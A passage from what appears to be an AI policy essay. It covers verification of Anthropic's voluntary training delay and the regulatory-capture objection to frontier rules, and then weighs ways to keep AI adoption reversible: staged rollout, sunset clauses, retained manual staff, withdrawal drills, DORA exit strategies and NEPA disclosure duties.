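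Outsiders would struggle to confirm a voluntary delay. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can see when training starts. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its securities filing on 26 October, so the news in November was partly old. The 14-day wait exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Evaluators who work inside the company could check this. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

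David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the measures impose fixed costs, which big companies can absorb and makers of small custom models can't. He is right that fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

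How far the objection applies depends on whom the rules cover. Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, not for a small model that a firm adapts to handle its customers' invoices. The FRONTIER Act reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. Such thresholds protect small companies but leave a gap. Safety advocates warn that people can strip the safeguards from small downloadable models.

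The objection fits audits better than it fits the waiting period. A company in the lead loses the most by not using its newest model for three months, because its rivals can catch up in the meantime, so it would be unlikely to choose that rule to protect its position. Audits, licences and a federal law that overrides stricter state laws would be more useful to it, and harder to remove once smaller rivals had gone out of business.

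### Keeping a way back

Regulators who can't tell whether a change will be reversible can still require organisations to preserve the means of reversing it. The following measures differ in what triggers them and in what they preserve.

| Measure | What starts it | What it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | A decision to introduce or expand a system | The old service outside the trial, and a comparison | Delayed benefits, and running two services |
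| Sunset clause | A date in the law or permit | The need for a fresh decision | Renewal work and uncertainty for users |
| Retained manual capacity | The automation of a task | People who can do and teach the work | Salaries |
| Withdrawal drill | A date in the calendar | Practice, and knowledge of the reversal cost | Slower service during the drill |
| Exit strategy | Reliance on a supplier for an important function | The ability to change supplier or take the work back | Planning, testing and spare capacity |
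| Disclosure of irreversible commitments | A proposal for a major public project | Information before the commitment | Studies and delay |

Staged rollout gives the best opportunity to learn, and the Colorado child welfare trial is good evidence of this. But such a trial can take more than a year, and a manager under pressure to save money may not wait that long. If only 40 of the 200 benefits offices had switched at first, there would have been four offices with trained officers for each one that might need to switch back. That protection disappears if the expansion continues before the results arrive, so a rule for staged rollout should make each expansion depend on a result, not a date.

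**Sunset clauses** end a permission unless somebody renews it, so inertia no longer favours keeping it. Their record is mixed. The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. France allowed AI analysis of security video for the 2024 Olympics as an experiment that would end in March 2025. An evaluation committee found that the software detected some events well and others poorly. Parliament voted to extend the experiment anyway, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because lawmakers had added it to an unrelated bill.

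If a sunset clause ended the permit for an AI benefits system when the agency had no officers left, legislators would have to renew the permit or stop paying claimants. The clause therefore also needs to require the agency to keep enough officers to handle claims without the system.

An agency can calculate the cost of retaining manual capacity. Suppose it needs 100 officers to run without its AI system, each costs €60,000 a year, and each can train one newcomer a year. Keeping 20 officers costs €1.2 million a year and allows a return to manual operation in three years. Keeping 25 costs €1.5 million a year and allows a return in two years, while keeping 50 costs €3 million a year and allows a return in one. The first five extra officers seem well worth their cost, but the next 25 are worth paying for only if a year's delay would do serious damage.

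Retained officers should also decide real cases regularly so that they keep their skills. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that occasional practice may not be enough.

**Withdrawal drills** test whether that capacity works, and they cause the least disruption while an organisation depends little on its system. Suppose a region falls 4,000 claims short in the first week without the system. If staff then cut the weekly shortfall by half each week, the drill delays 8,000 claims in total, but if they cut it by only a fifth, it delays 20,000. An agency that postpones its first drill may come to depend on the system so heavily that a drill would be too disruptive to run. Some claimants would also need protection during a drill, such as automatic provisional payments, so that they don't lose their homes because of it.

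The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an **exit strategy** for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking regulatory requirements or harming its service to clients. It must document its plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house.

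An AI model that a bank rents to assess loans could easily fall under these duties. But the bank could satisfy them by planning to move to another company's model. DORA protects firms from dependence on a supplier, but it doesn't require them to keep people who could assess loans without AI. The plans may also fail together. If 50 banks all name the same alternative supplier, each plan can look sound even if that supplier could take on only five of the banks. DORA requires firms to consider how concentrated their suppliers are, and European authorities directly oversee the suppliers that matter most to the financial system. DORA has applied for less than two years, so there is little evidence on how the plans would work if a large supplier failed.

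**A duty to disclose irreversible commitments** has existed in US law since the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Before a major action that would significantly affect the environment, a federal agency must publish a detailed statement that covers "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" the action would involve. In 2023 Congress narrowed the requirement to commitments of federal resources.

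The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency may still cause a permanent loss if it has first described that loss accurately. The statements also take a long time to prepare. Those completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, according to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, and in 2023 Congress set a general deadline of two years. The damage the Act has prevented is hard to count because agencies may drop or change a harmful project before they publish anything about it.

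Courts have nevertheless made good use of irreversibility to decide when an agency must do its environmental study. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a case about oil and gas leases in Montana's national forests, a federal appeals court required the study before the government lost its power to refuse development. Some leases let the government forbid all surface activity, and it could sell those before completing an environmental impact statement. Others gave up that power, so the government had to complete the statement before selling them, even though no one had drilled yet.

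The same test would suit a public agency that buys an AI system. If the agency can cancel the contract cheaply and still has its case officers, it could sign first and study the effects during a trial. If the contract's savings depend on dismissing the officers, the agency should publish, before signing, what it would take to get them back. Canada's questionnaire includes a question about whether a system's effects on a client are reversible, but an agency can answer it honestly and still dismiss the officers who are its last alternative to the system. A disclosure duty would cover that loss, and would apply while the officers could still be consulted.
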